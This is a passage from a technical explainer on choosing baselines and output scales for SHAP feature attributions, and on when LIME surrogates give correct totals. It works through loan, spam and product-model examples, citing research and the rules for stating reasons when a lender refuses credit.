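Smaller neighbourhoods change the signs of the contributions and also make them smaller. In the linear example, suppose the weighted averages near (12, 3) are 11.5 and 3.1. The base value is then 33.7, and the contributions are 1 and 0.3. As the neighbourhood shrinks around the input, the local averages approach the input's own values and every contribution approaches zero. To compare explanations from different neighbourhoods, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing the contributions by their standard deviation or by the sum of their absolute values. The scaled contributions show relative importance, but they no longer add up to a difference between predictions.

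There is no natural bandwidth, so the authors recommend plotting the contributions over a range of bandwidths. This takes little computation, because the method can reuse the same predictions with new weights. Choosing a distance measure is harder. Their experiments use straight-line distance, which they warn can mislead when there are many features. Small neighbourhoods also give unstable results where data are sparse. In tests of how well the explanations predicted the model's output near an input, small neighbourhoods did better than large ones, but the advantage was smaller for datasets with more features.

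### Comparing with a decision threshold

A bank that approves loans above a certain score may have little interest in the average score. Its applicants want to know why they fell short of the threshold. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, therefore start from an input whose prediction lies exactly on the threshold. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic kind of neural network.)

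Many inputs usually share that prediction, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Izzo and colleagues first consider a model in which each feature pushes the output in only one direction. They start every feature at its least favourable value and move them all towards their most favourable values at the same pace, measured in percentiles. The output rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it must cross the threshold.

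For the linear example, suppose that x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 20 and x₂ from 0 to 8, and that a lender approves scores of at least 44. The first feature raises the score and the second lowers it. After a fraction p of the journey, the features are at 20p and 8(1 − p), and the score is

20 + 2 × 20p − 3 × 8(1 − p) = 64p − 4.

This equals 44 when p = 0.75, so the baseline input is (15, 2). For the applicant at (12, 3), the contributions are −6 and −3, which add up to 35 − 44 = −9. Measured from the average prediction of 28, they were +4 and +3. The applicant is better than average on both features but worse on both than the baseline on the threshold.

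Networks with several layers need one such search for each unit, working backwards from the output, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues compared their baseline with four alternatives on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults. In one test, they removed features by setting them to the baseline and tracked how far the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), were from zero. Only their own baseline made this distance fall steadily to zero on all the data. This is largely due to the test's design, since the threshold was a probability of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero.

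In a second, more independent test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the most important features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. A reference sample from the whole dataset did best on the synthetic data, and the threshold baseline did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two baselines rank features equally well. The case for their baseline therefore rests on what the total means rather than on better detection of important features. They left regression models to later work.

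A constructed baseline may not resemble any real applicant. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use real cases instead. Their reference population for a rejected applicant is the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. They argue that someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from being compared with similar accepted customers than with all customers, many of whom own homes and have held accounts for years. In one of their illustrations, a feature counts in the applicant's favour when the reference population is the whole training set, but against the applicant when it is similar people who were accepted.

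The base value here is the average score of the rejected applicant's accepted neighbours. This average lies on the accepted side of the threshold and approaches it only as the neighbours' scores do. Each applicant has a different set of neighbours, so the contributions for two rejected applicants with the same score can add up to different totals.

A contribution does not show whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature, so Albini and colleagues add an arrow to each one, pointing from the applicant's value towards the average among the accepted neighbours. They then simulated users for up to 4,000 rejected cases from each of three datasets, two on loans and one on wine quality. Each user changed only the highest-ranked features among those counting against them, and the researchers measured how far those features had to move to reverse the decision. Explanations based on accepted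 neighbours led to smaller changes more often than not on all three datasets, and the advantage tended to grow with the number of features users could change.

The new method had an advantage in the comparison because its arrows were specific to each applicant, while the competing explanations had to use one set for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of the reference population from that of better arrows. The authors also stress that real people may not act on explanations as assumed.

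### Comparing with inputs that have average predictions

Two baselines can have the same base value but give different contributions. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the model is x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature contributes 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. The prediction is 0 at both baselines, so the contributions add up to 1 in both cases.

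Hentschel's proposal relies on this freedom. It keeps the average prediction as the base value but changes the reference population from the whole dataset to the inputs whose predictions are close to that average. Hentschel argues that the reference population should depend on the question. If the question is why a prediction differs from the average prediction, the natural comparison is with inputs that the model scores as average. The whole dataset gives the average prediction only because predictions far above it offset predictions far below it. The average input may not receive the average prediction, and a baseline constructed to receive it may not resemble any input in the data.

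The method selects a fixed number of real inputs, such as 100, whose predictions are closest to the average. It then shifts the selection slightly toward higher or lower predictions until its mean prediction is as close as possible to the overall average. The selected inputs can be used directly as background data in SHAP. Hentschel also describes a version for classifiers that selects inputs near the decision threshold.

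In a linear model with normally distributed features, the new population makes no difference, because inputs with an average prediction also have average feature values on the whole. With other distributions it can matter a great deal. Suppose the population for the worked example consists of four inputs:

| Input | Prediction |
|---|---|
| (13, 6) | 28 |
| (13, 6) | 28 |
| (12, 2) | 38 |
| (2, 2) | 18 |

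The features average 10 and 4, and the average prediction is 28, as before. Compared with the average of all four inputs, (12, 3) has contributions of 4 and 3. Hentschel's population would contain only the two inputs at (13, 6), which would change the contributions to −2 and 9 but leave their total at 7.

Hentschel's regression example uses the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with independent, normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input is 1. An input with x₁ near its average of zero has a prediction of 2 only if x₂ is about 1, so inputs with near-average predictions tend to have high values of x₂. When contributions are measured against these inputs, those of x₁ and x₂ average 0.62 and −0.56 over the inputs that Hentschel explains. A simulated population with the same property gave almost the same averages, 0.60 and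 −0.53. Both averages would be zero if the contributions were measured against the whole population.

The two averages, 0.62 and −0.56, measure departures from the overall average, so they should sum to zero, but they sum to 0.06. The same discrepancy appears for every reference population in the experiment, so the explained inputs must have had an average prediction of about 2.06. Hentschel reports using a million inputs, but a sample that large would almost never miss the true average of 2 by more than 0.01, so the actual number was probably much smaller. This does not affect the comparison between reference populations, because the same inputs were used for all of them.

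For the digit network, Hentschel measured the standardised gap between each reference population's average output and the average over the data. The gap was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average image, 0.27 for a random sample of 100 images and 0.16 for the proposed selection. The proposed selection gives the same images each time, so its results don't vary as those from random draws do.

These results show that the method achieves its aim of a base value that is close to the average prediction and has no random variation, but not that its contributions describe the network better. Using every row of the data would also remove the random variation, and would match the average exactly, if the analyst had enough computing time. In the regression example, the proposal also gives an input whose x₂ is exactly the population average a contribution of about −0.56 from x₂, which a reader would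 probably misread as a sign that the value is low.

Hentschel states several limits of the method. Coalitions still combine values from the chosen reference inputs with those of the explained input, and the combinations may be unrealistic. If few inputs have predictions near the average, the analyst has to widen the window and should report the remaining gap. This could easily happen with a confident classifier, because most of its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the average falls in between. Problems with very many classes may need further simplification. The selection is fixed only for a given dataset and model, so new data or retraining can change it.

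### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to choose a reference population well before SHAP existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) interprets the regulation in an official commentary, and the Act legally protects lenders who follow that commentary in good faith.

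The commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons when a denial rests on a credit scoring system. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method takes the average over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other takes it over all applicants. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

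If the total score is a sum of points for separate factors, the applicant's points on a factor minus the average points are exactly the centred contribution of that factor. The two methods differ only in the reference population. In a made-up case with a passing score of 100, they lead to different reasons:

| | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, applicants who just passed | Contribution |
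|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | −5 | 52 | −12 |
| Income | 25 | 40 | −15 | 30 | −5 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | −5 | 19 | −4 |
| Total | 80 | 105 | −25 | 101 | −21 |

The main reason for the denial is income when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but payment history when the comparison is with those who just passed. Applicants who just passed tend to have modest incomes too, and they passed because they had paid their debts on time. This group is close to Hentschel's population for a decision threshold, except that it includes only people on the passing side.

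The commentary also lets lenders calculate the averages either while developing the scoring system or while using it. If the mix of applicants changes between those times, the choice of when to calculate them can change the stated reasons for a denial, even though the applicant's score and the passing score stay the same.

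## Log-odds, probabilities and other output scales

Local additivity holds on the scale on which the analyst calculates the contributions. For logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the natural scale is the log-odds. With two features and a probability p, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Suppose a spam filter checks whether an email contains a link (x₁) and the word "prize" (x₂), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its log-odds of spam are −2 + 4x₁ + 2x₂. Half of all emails contain neither and half contain both, so the two kinds of email have log-odds of −2 and 4, and the average is 1. For an email with both, the link contributes 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the word contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. These add up to 3, which is the email's log-odds of 4 minus the average of 1.

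The same sum fails for probabilities. Log-odds of −2 and 4 convert to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.98, which average 0.55. But the average log-odds of 1 converts to 0.73. The two numbers differ because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The curve also means that one log-odds contribution has no fixed size in probability. A contribution of 1 has these effects:

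| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Probability after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

### Ways to explain a probability

An analyst can explain the spam filter's output of 0.98 in several ways. In each row below, the base value and the two contributions add up to the prediction.

| Method | Base value | Link | "Prize" | Prediction |
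|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the log-odds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values of the probability | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Log-odds converted in order, link first | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Log-odds converted in order, "prize" first | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Log-odds rescaled for each reference email | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The simplest option is to report log-odds. Readers who find them hard to interpret can exponentiate the contributions to get factors that multiply the odds. The link multiplies the odds of spam by 7.4 and the word by 2.7, in either order and whatever the starting odds. Other models are additive on this scale too. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that in a naive Bayes classifier with two classes, a feature's log-odds term and its Shapley value differ only by a constant that is the same for every input.

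The second option is to calculate Shapley values with the probability as the output. If only the link is in the coalition, the word varies over the two kinds of email and the average probability is (0.88 + 0.98)/2 = 0.93. If only the word is in the coalition, the average is (0.50 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74. The link's Shapley value is therefore

½ [(0.93 − 0.55) + (0.98 − 0.74)] = 0.31.

These contributions start from the true average probability, but they have no simple formula like βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). Features interact in probability even when they do not interact in log-odds. For example, a link raises the probability of spam by 0.76 in an email without the word "prize" and by 0.48 in an email with it.

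The third option is to start at the converted base value, add the log-odds contributions one at a time, and convert the running total after each step. SHAP's decision plots, which trace a path from the base value to the prediction, can do this with a setting that converts log-odds to probabilities, as *SHAP Decision Plots* demonstrates. The size of each step depends on the order. In the spam example, the link and the word each have a larger step when added first. Averaging the two orders gives 0.16 and 0.09, but these still start from 0.73 rather than from the average probability.

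*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a compromise that avoids both problems. It compares the explained input with one reference input at a time. When the reference is an email that contains neither feature, the log-odds contributions are 4 and 2, and the explained email's probability is higher by 0.86. The method divides the 0.86 in the same proportion, into 0.58 and 0.29. The other kind of reference email is identical to the explained one, so both contributions are zero. Averaging over the two kinds of reference gives 0.29 and 0.14. These contributions have the exact total because the total is exact for every reference input, but individually they only approximate the Shapley values of 0.31 and 0.12. The documentation of Interpret-Community, another explanation library, likewise describes its probability option for tree models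 as an approximate scaling of log-odds.

Even two explanations in log-odds can have different base values. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the contributions for some of the company's models add up to the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the average predicted probability. For the spam filter, that makes the base value 0.20 instead of 1. Applying the Shapley formula to the log-odds of averaged probabilities gives contributions of 2.68 for the link and 1.12 for the word, so the simple formula doesn't hold under this convention either.

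Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give a reason to average probabilities before converting to log-odds. They want to measure how much a fact about a loan applicant changes the odds of default. If applicants who are otherwise alike default 10% of the time, and learning about this applicant's credit card use raises the figure to 20%, the odds are multiplied by 2.25 and the log-odds rise by 0.81. The 10% is the default rate of a mixed group, so it is an average of probabilities. Averaging log-odds gives a different result. In their example, log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2, but the average probability has log-odds of only 1.05. Their argument concerns evidence about default, but an analyst who wants to know how a logistic regression arrived at its score can reasonably average the log-odds.

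### How often the scale changes the explanation

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, work out how far explanations of log-odds and probabilities can diverge for the same logistic regression. They assume two independent, normally distributed features and approximate the logistic curve with a normal cumulative distribution curve to derive formulas for the Shapley values of the probability. Unlike the linear formula for log-odds, these formulas include the values and variances of both features.

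On the probability scale, a feature with an average value can have a positive contribution. Suppose the average log-odds are 1, and the two features' effects on the log-odds have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input with average values for both features has log-odds contributions of zero. Its probability is 0.73, but the average probability is 0.64, because the curve flattens at the top, so low predictions pull the average down more than high ones pull it up. The formulas divide the difference of 0.09 into about 0.07 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second. Kumar and Chandran attribute these contributions to the reduction in uncertainty when a feature's value becomes known.

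They then simulated a million inputs for each of several settings and counted how often the two explanations disagreed:

| Average log-odds | Standard deviations of the effects | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

With little variation, every input lies on a short stretch of the curve that is almost straight, so the scale hardly matters. The last row is an extreme case in which nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1. The middle rows are more realistic. The explanations in those rows usually agree, but a lender with thousands of applicants would still see many contributions change sign.

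Kumar and Chandran conclude that the explained output should match how the model is used, so a bank that only accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. They point out the drawback that the contributions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

The output can also be the model's error. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from US health survey data for 1999–2008, then tested it on later surveys in which they had deliberately changed some people's weights from kilograms to pounds. Contributions to the prediction looked much the same overall as in the training data, which made the unit change hard to spot. Contributions to the error showed that the inflated weights caused large errors, but only among people who had died. Higher weight lowered the predicted risk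 of death, so the unit change made the model's correct predictions for survivors more confident.

### Why a converted base value differs from the average label

The forum post *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier* shows the difference between the scales. A user of XGBoost, a library for models made of many decision trees, added SHAP's base value to the contributions for each case and got the model's log-odds, as expected. But when the user converted the base value to a probability, it did not equal the average of the 0/1 training labels.

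The change of scale alone can cause this. Suppose the spam filter is a logistic regression fitted with an intercept, and the reference population is the whole training set. The average predicted probability then equals the share of spam, 0.55, but the converted base value is still 0.73. For a rare outcome, the converted base value is usually below the average probability. If the log-odds are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, the converted base value is 0.05 and the average probability is about 0.13.

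The reference population can add a second difference. The user gave SHAP no background data, and in that case, according to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer relies on the number of training examples that followed each path in the trees. XGBoost, however, records cover, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the model's loss, its measure of error. The blog post *XGBoost* (2019) reproduces the library's base value for a model of insurance claims by weighting each leaf by its cover. The post's figures also show that cover is not a count of examples, since the total is 7,834 in the first tree and 6,887 in the second, even though the two trees have identical splits and the same policies pass through both.

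For yes-or-no outcomes, the second derivative for one training example is p(1 − p), where p is the model's prediction before it adds the next tree. An email with a probability of 0.12 has a weight of 0.105, and one with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of 0.018. The base value is therefore an average over the training data that gives more weight to uncertain cases, and the weights differ from tree to tree.

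The user can remove this second difference by supplying the training data as background. The base value then comes from the model's average log-odds over those rows, as an answer to the question *Calculation of expected_value in SHAP explanations of XGBoost Classifier* explains. The difference due to scale remains unless the user also selects SHAP's "probability" output, which works only with background data. The base value should then match the average predicted probability over the background rows, which in a tree model need not equal the average label.

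XGBoost's intercept is easy to confuse with the base value, but it is only the starting point for training. The base value also includes the average output of all the trees. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the library has estimated the intercept from the labels by default since version 2.0.0, and stores it as a probability.

By default, SHAP explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds and scikit-learn's random forest classifiers in probabilities, without warning that the scales differ. A contribution of 0.3 is therefore modest for an XGBoost classifier but large for a random forest.

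### Several classes

A model with more than two classes usually calculates a score, or logit, for each class. It then converts the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the amount cancels in the softmax fraction. Contributions to the raw scores are therefore partly arbitrary. A developer could add 3x₁ to every class's score without changing any probability, but the contribution of x₁ to every score would change.

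Hentschel avoids the problem by explaining centred logits, which are the scores minus their average across the classes. Scores of 5, 2 and −1 average 2, so the centred logits are 3, 0 and −3. This centring removes any amount common to all the classes, and is different from centring a feature's effect. With two classes, the centred logits are plus and minus half the log-odds, so the contributions are half the size of contributions to the log-odds.

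The centred logits for any input add up to zero across the classes. Their averages for any coalition therefore also add up to zero, as do the changes in those averages when a feature joins the coalition. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, so each feature's contributions add up to zero across the classes. If a feature contributes positively to one class, it must therefore contribute negatively to at least one other.

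This argument requires all the classes to share one reference population. Suppose a feature has coefficients of 2, −0.5 and −1.5 in the centred logits of classes A, B and C. Its value is 3 and its average is 1, so it contributes 4, −1 and −3, which add up to zero. If the analyst uses a different population for class B, in which the feature averages 2, the contribution to B becomes −0.5 and the sum becomes 0.5. Hentschel's method therefore uses a single set of reference inputs for all the classes.

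XGBoost builds separate trees and returns a set of contributions for each class. An analyst can centre these by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. Each feature's centred contributions then add up to zero across the classes whatever the reference populations were, so the zero sum does not confirm that the classes shared a reference population.

A centred logit also doesn't determine the probability of its class. With centred logits of 2, 2 and −4, the first class has a probability of 0.50. With 1, −0.5 and −0.5, its centred logit is lower but its probability is 0.69, because no other class has an equally high logit. A feature can therefore contribute negatively to a class's centred logit while making the class more probable.

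## When a local linear approximation gives the right total

Analysts mostly want explanations of models that are not linear. One popular shortcut is to fit a linear model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the complex model near a single input, and to compute the feature contributions from its coefficients. Because the surrogate is linear, these contributions add up exactly to its prediction minus its average prediction. Whether this total is also right for the complex model depends on the surrogate's error at that input and its error in the average prediction.

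### Two errors that have to be equal

Let f be the complex model and let g be the surrogate,

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₚzₚ.

Let μ be the average input over the reference population. The surrogate's centred contributions are bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), and since the intercept cancels, they add up to g(x) − g(μ). The right total is f(x) − E[f(X)]. The surrogate's total therefore misses by

[g(x) − g(μ)] − [f(x) − E[f(X)]] = [g(x) − f(x)] − [g(μ) − E[f(X)]].

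The bracket [g(x) − f(x)] is the surrogate's error at the explained input. Because g is linear, its output for the average input, g(μ), is also its average prediction, so [g(μ) − E[f(X)]] is the surrogate's average error over the reference population. The total is right exactly when the error at x equals the average error.

Both errors could be zero, but the usual ways of fitting a surrogate make only one of them zero or small. A surrogate fitted to predictions near x should be accurate there but may be far off for the rest of the population. A linear model fitted by least squares to the predictions for the whole population has an average error of zero, but it may be far off at x.

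The errors can also be equal without being zero. Adding 10 to a surrogate's intercept shifts all its errors by 10 but leaves the total unchanged. The total depends only on the slopes, and the condition is a single equation that they must satisfy together.

### A product of two features

The rest of this section uses the example model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each has a mean of 1. The input is (3, 2), so the prediction is 6. The average prediction is 1 × 1 = 1, so the contributions should add up to 5.

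The most local surrogate possible is the tangent plane, which matches the model's value and slopes at x. At (3, 2), the prediction rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by 3 for each unit of x₂, so the contributions are 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and 3 × (2 − 1) = 3, which add up to 7. The least local surrogate is the best linear fit to the whole population. It has a slope of 1 for both features, so its contributions are 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

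| Surrogate | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Error at x | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent plane at (3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Best fit to the population | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The tangent plane is perfect at the input and still gives a total that is too high by 2. The cause is the interaction between the features, which shows up when the model is written in terms of distances from the means:

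x₁x₂ = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

At (3, 2), the four terms are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the last is the interaction. The tangent plane adds the full interaction to each feature's own term, giving 2 + 2 for x₁ and 1 + 2 for x₂, so it counts the interaction twice. The fit to the population leaves the interaction out. The Shapley values, 3 and 2, split it equally between the features.

The tangent plane's total can also be too low. At (3, 0), the interaction term is −2, and the total is −3 instead of −1. Interactions among more features make the error larger. A product of three centred features enters the total three times, because multiplying each factor by the slope with respect to it gives the whole product.

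A surrogate with slopes of 1.5 and 2 would reproduce the Shapley values in this example. Slopes of 5 and −5 would also give the right total, but the slope for x₂ would have the wrong sign, because the model's prediction at (3, 2) rises with x₂.

### Curvature in one feature

The total can be wrong even without interactions. For f(x) = x², where x again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the prediction at x = 2 is 4 and the average prediction is 1. The only feature should therefore contribute 3, but the tangent at x = 2 has a slope of 4, which gives a contribution of 4 × 2 = 8.

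The excess of 5 has two parts. At the mean, the tangent line is at −4 and the curve is at 0, which accounts for 4. The other 1 is the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for the average input. For x² in general, the excess is (x − μ)² plus the variance, so at x = μ it still equals the variance.

If a model curves upwards everywhere, its tangent plane at x matches the model at x and never lies above it elsewhere. The plane's average prediction is therefore at most the model's average prediction, so its total can be too high but never too low. The reverse is true for a model that curves downwards everywhere.

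Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, derive the correction that a tangent plane needs. They expand the Shapley value as a Taylor series around the explained input. The leading part for feature i is its tangent contribution, and the next part subtracts

½ Σₖ E[(xᵢ − Xᵢ)(xₖ − Xₖ)] ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xₖ,

where the sum runs over all features k, including i. For the product, this is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 for each feature, which turns 4 and 3 into the Shapley values of 3 and 2. For x², it is ½ × 5 × 2 = 5, which turns 8 into 3. The correction is exact in these two cases because the third derivatives are zero. Other models need further terms, and a linear surrogate contains no information about any of them.

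Idé and Abe also point out that a surrogate fitted without a penalty to real feature values very close to x estimates the model's slopes. Such a surrogate therefore has the same problem as the tangent plane. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, usually uses neither real feature values nor samples very close to x, so its totals are wrong in other ways.

### How LIME builds its surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier or regression model. LIME represents the input as on/off features that a person can understand, such as whether each word of an email is present. It turns some of these features off at random, records the model's predictions for the altered inputs, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original.

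For tables of numbers, the software has to create the switches. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure:

1. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. If a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 20, the bins are 0–5, 5–10, 10–15 and 15–20, and a value of 12 falls in the third.
2. It generates 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin. It does this separately for each feature, so any correlations in the data disappear.
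3. It converts each artificial input into zeros and ones. A feature gets a 1 if its value is in the same bin as the explained input's value, and a 0 otherwise.
4. It gives each artificial input a weight of exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that got a 0 and ν is a setting called the kernel width.
5. It obtains the model's prediction for each artificial input and fits a linear model to the zeros and ones by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

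The weights are less local than the method's name suggests. According to the documentation of LIME, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. An artificial input that differs from the explained one in every bin then has a weight of exp(−0.89), or 0.41, however many features there are. It counts 41% as much as an artificial input in exactly the same bins. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which would make this 51%.)

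The coefficients also differ from those in earlier sections, which were changes in the output per unit of a feature. As Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy*, a coefficient here compares having the feature inside its bin with having it outside. Like a contribution, it is in the units of the output, so readers can easily mistake it for one.

The blog post *LIME* (2016), which accompanied Ribeiro and colleagues' paper, treats each word's coefficient as the amount the prediction would drop if that word were removed. In its example, a classifier gives an email a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. According to the post, removing both words would lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This calculation does not require an average prediction.

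The explained input has a 1 for every feature, so the surrogate's prediction for it is the intercept plus all the coefficients. The fit does not force this sum to equal f(x). LIME's software returns the surrogate's prediction alongside the coefficients, so users can compare it with f(x). The intercept is the surrogate's prediction when every feature is 0, which describes an input that falls outside the explained input's bin for every feature. It is not the average prediction of either the surrogate or the model.

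The linear surrogate in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper has no intercept, as Pei (2018) notes in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*. Its output is therefore zero when every binary feature is 0, and its coefficients have to add up to approximately f(x) rather than f(x) − E[f(X)]. The LIME software, however, does fit an intercept.

### Fitting the example's four coalitions

The running example is small enough to fit by hand if we leave out the binning and the random sampling. Let a feature that is switched off vary over the reference population. There are then four coalitions. With x₁ kept at 3 and x₂ averaging 1, for example, the average prediction is 3. Suppose the weight halves for each feature that is switched off:

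| Features kept | Average prediction | Weight | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1/4 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| x₁ only | 3 | 1/2 | 3.44 | 0.44 |
| x₂ only | 2 | 1/2 | 2.44 | 0.44 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 5.78 | −0.22 |

The weighted least-squares fit has an intercept of 0.11 and coefficients of 3.33 and 2.33. The coefficients add up to 5.67 instead of the right total of 5, and the surrogate predicts 5.78 instead of the model's prediction of 6.

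The two-error condition applies here with the empty coalition in place of the population average. The surrogate's error is −0.22 when both features are kept and −0.89 when neither is, so the total is too high by the difference, 0.67.

The coefficients are weighted averages. Switching on x₁ raises the prediction by 4 if x₂ is on and by 2 if it is off. Cases with x₂ on have twice the weight, so x₁'s coefficient is (2 × 4 + 2)/3, or 3.33. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a formula with the same structure for models that are products of one-feature terms. A feature's coefficient is the change in its own term from outside its bin to inside, multiplied by the weighted averages of the other terms. In the example, x₁ changes by 2 and the weighted average of x₂ is 5/3, which again gives 3.33.

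The total depends on how quickly the weights fall:

| Weight factor for each feature switched off | Intercept | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Surrogate's prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.93 |
| 1/2 | 0.11 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 5.67 | 5.78 | 0.95 |
| 1/10 | −0.65 | 3.82 | 2.82 | 6.64 | 5.98 | 0.99 |
| Almost 0 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the surrogate's prediction is the worst in the table, but its total is exactly right. Its errors for the full and the empty coalition are both −0.5, so they cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. As the fit becomes more local, the prediction approaches 6 and R², the share of variation that the surrogate accounts for, approaches 1. But the total moves away from the correct value of 5, and the contributions in the last row are the same as the tangent plane's.

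This matters because an analyst who sees a poor surrogate will probably make it more local. In its MATLAB documentation, MathWorks suggests doing this with a smaller kernel width in an example where the model assigns a company a credit rating of B but the surrogate does not. MathWorks warns that the predictions may still differ if the input is an outlier or lies near a decision boundary. A smaller width is a sensible remedy for a surrogate that is wrong at the input, but it would make the total worse in the running example.

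At the least-squares minimum, the weighted errors add up to zero over all four coalitions, over the two that include x₁, and over the two that include x₂. The weighted errors of the full and empty coalitions must therefore be equal. If the empty coalition has a quarter of the full coalition's weight, its error is four times as large, as in the first table (−0.89 against −0.22). The unweighted errors, which determine the total, are equal only if these two coalitions have equal weights or the features don't interact.

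Equal weights do not always give the right total. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three switches are all on and 0 otherwise. A linear model fitted to the eight coalitions with equal weights gives each switch a coefficient of 1/4, because turning on a switch changes the output in one of the four combinations of the other two. The coefficients add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME chooses its weights heuristically and so loses local accuracy, consistency or both. Their regression method, KernelSHAP, constrains the fit so that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

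Tabular LIME departs from this idealised fit in two ways. First, only one artificial input in four has a given feature in the same bin as the explained input, so distant inputs get more influence than the kernel weights alone suggest. This would lower the total in the running example. Second, the ridge penalty lowers the total slightly by shrinking the coefficients. With LIME's default penalty of 1 and 5,000 samples, 1,250 of each coalition, the total falls from 5.67 to 5.66. With only one sample of each coalition, the same penalty would shrink the coefficients to a third of their size.

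### The base value that fits a surrogate

A least-squares fit with an unpenalised intercept passes through the weighted means of its data, for any choice of weights. The natural base value of a local surrogate fitted this way is therefore the weighted average of the model's predictions on that data, rather than the average prediction over the reference population.

The proof follows the earlier one about average outcomes, but adds weights and replaces outcomes with the model's predictions. Let sample i have features zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₚ, model prediction yᵢ, and weight wᵢ.

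The penalty does not involve b₀, so setting the derivative with respect to b₀ to zero gives

Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − b₀ − b₁zᵢ₁ − … − bₚzᵢₚ) = 0.

Dividing by the sum of the weights turns each sum into a weighted average. If ȳ is the weighted average prediction and z̄ⱼ is the weighted average of feature j, then

ȳ = b₀ + b₁z̄₁ + … + bₚz̄ₚ = g(z̄).

This holds for ridge regression and also for the lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients.

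If we centre each feature on z̄ⱼ, the contributions add up to g(x) − ȳ. Of the two errors, only the one at x is left, because the fit has already made the weighted average error zero. In the four-coalition example, the weighted average prediction is

(¼ × 1 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 + 1 × 6) / 2¼ = 3.89,

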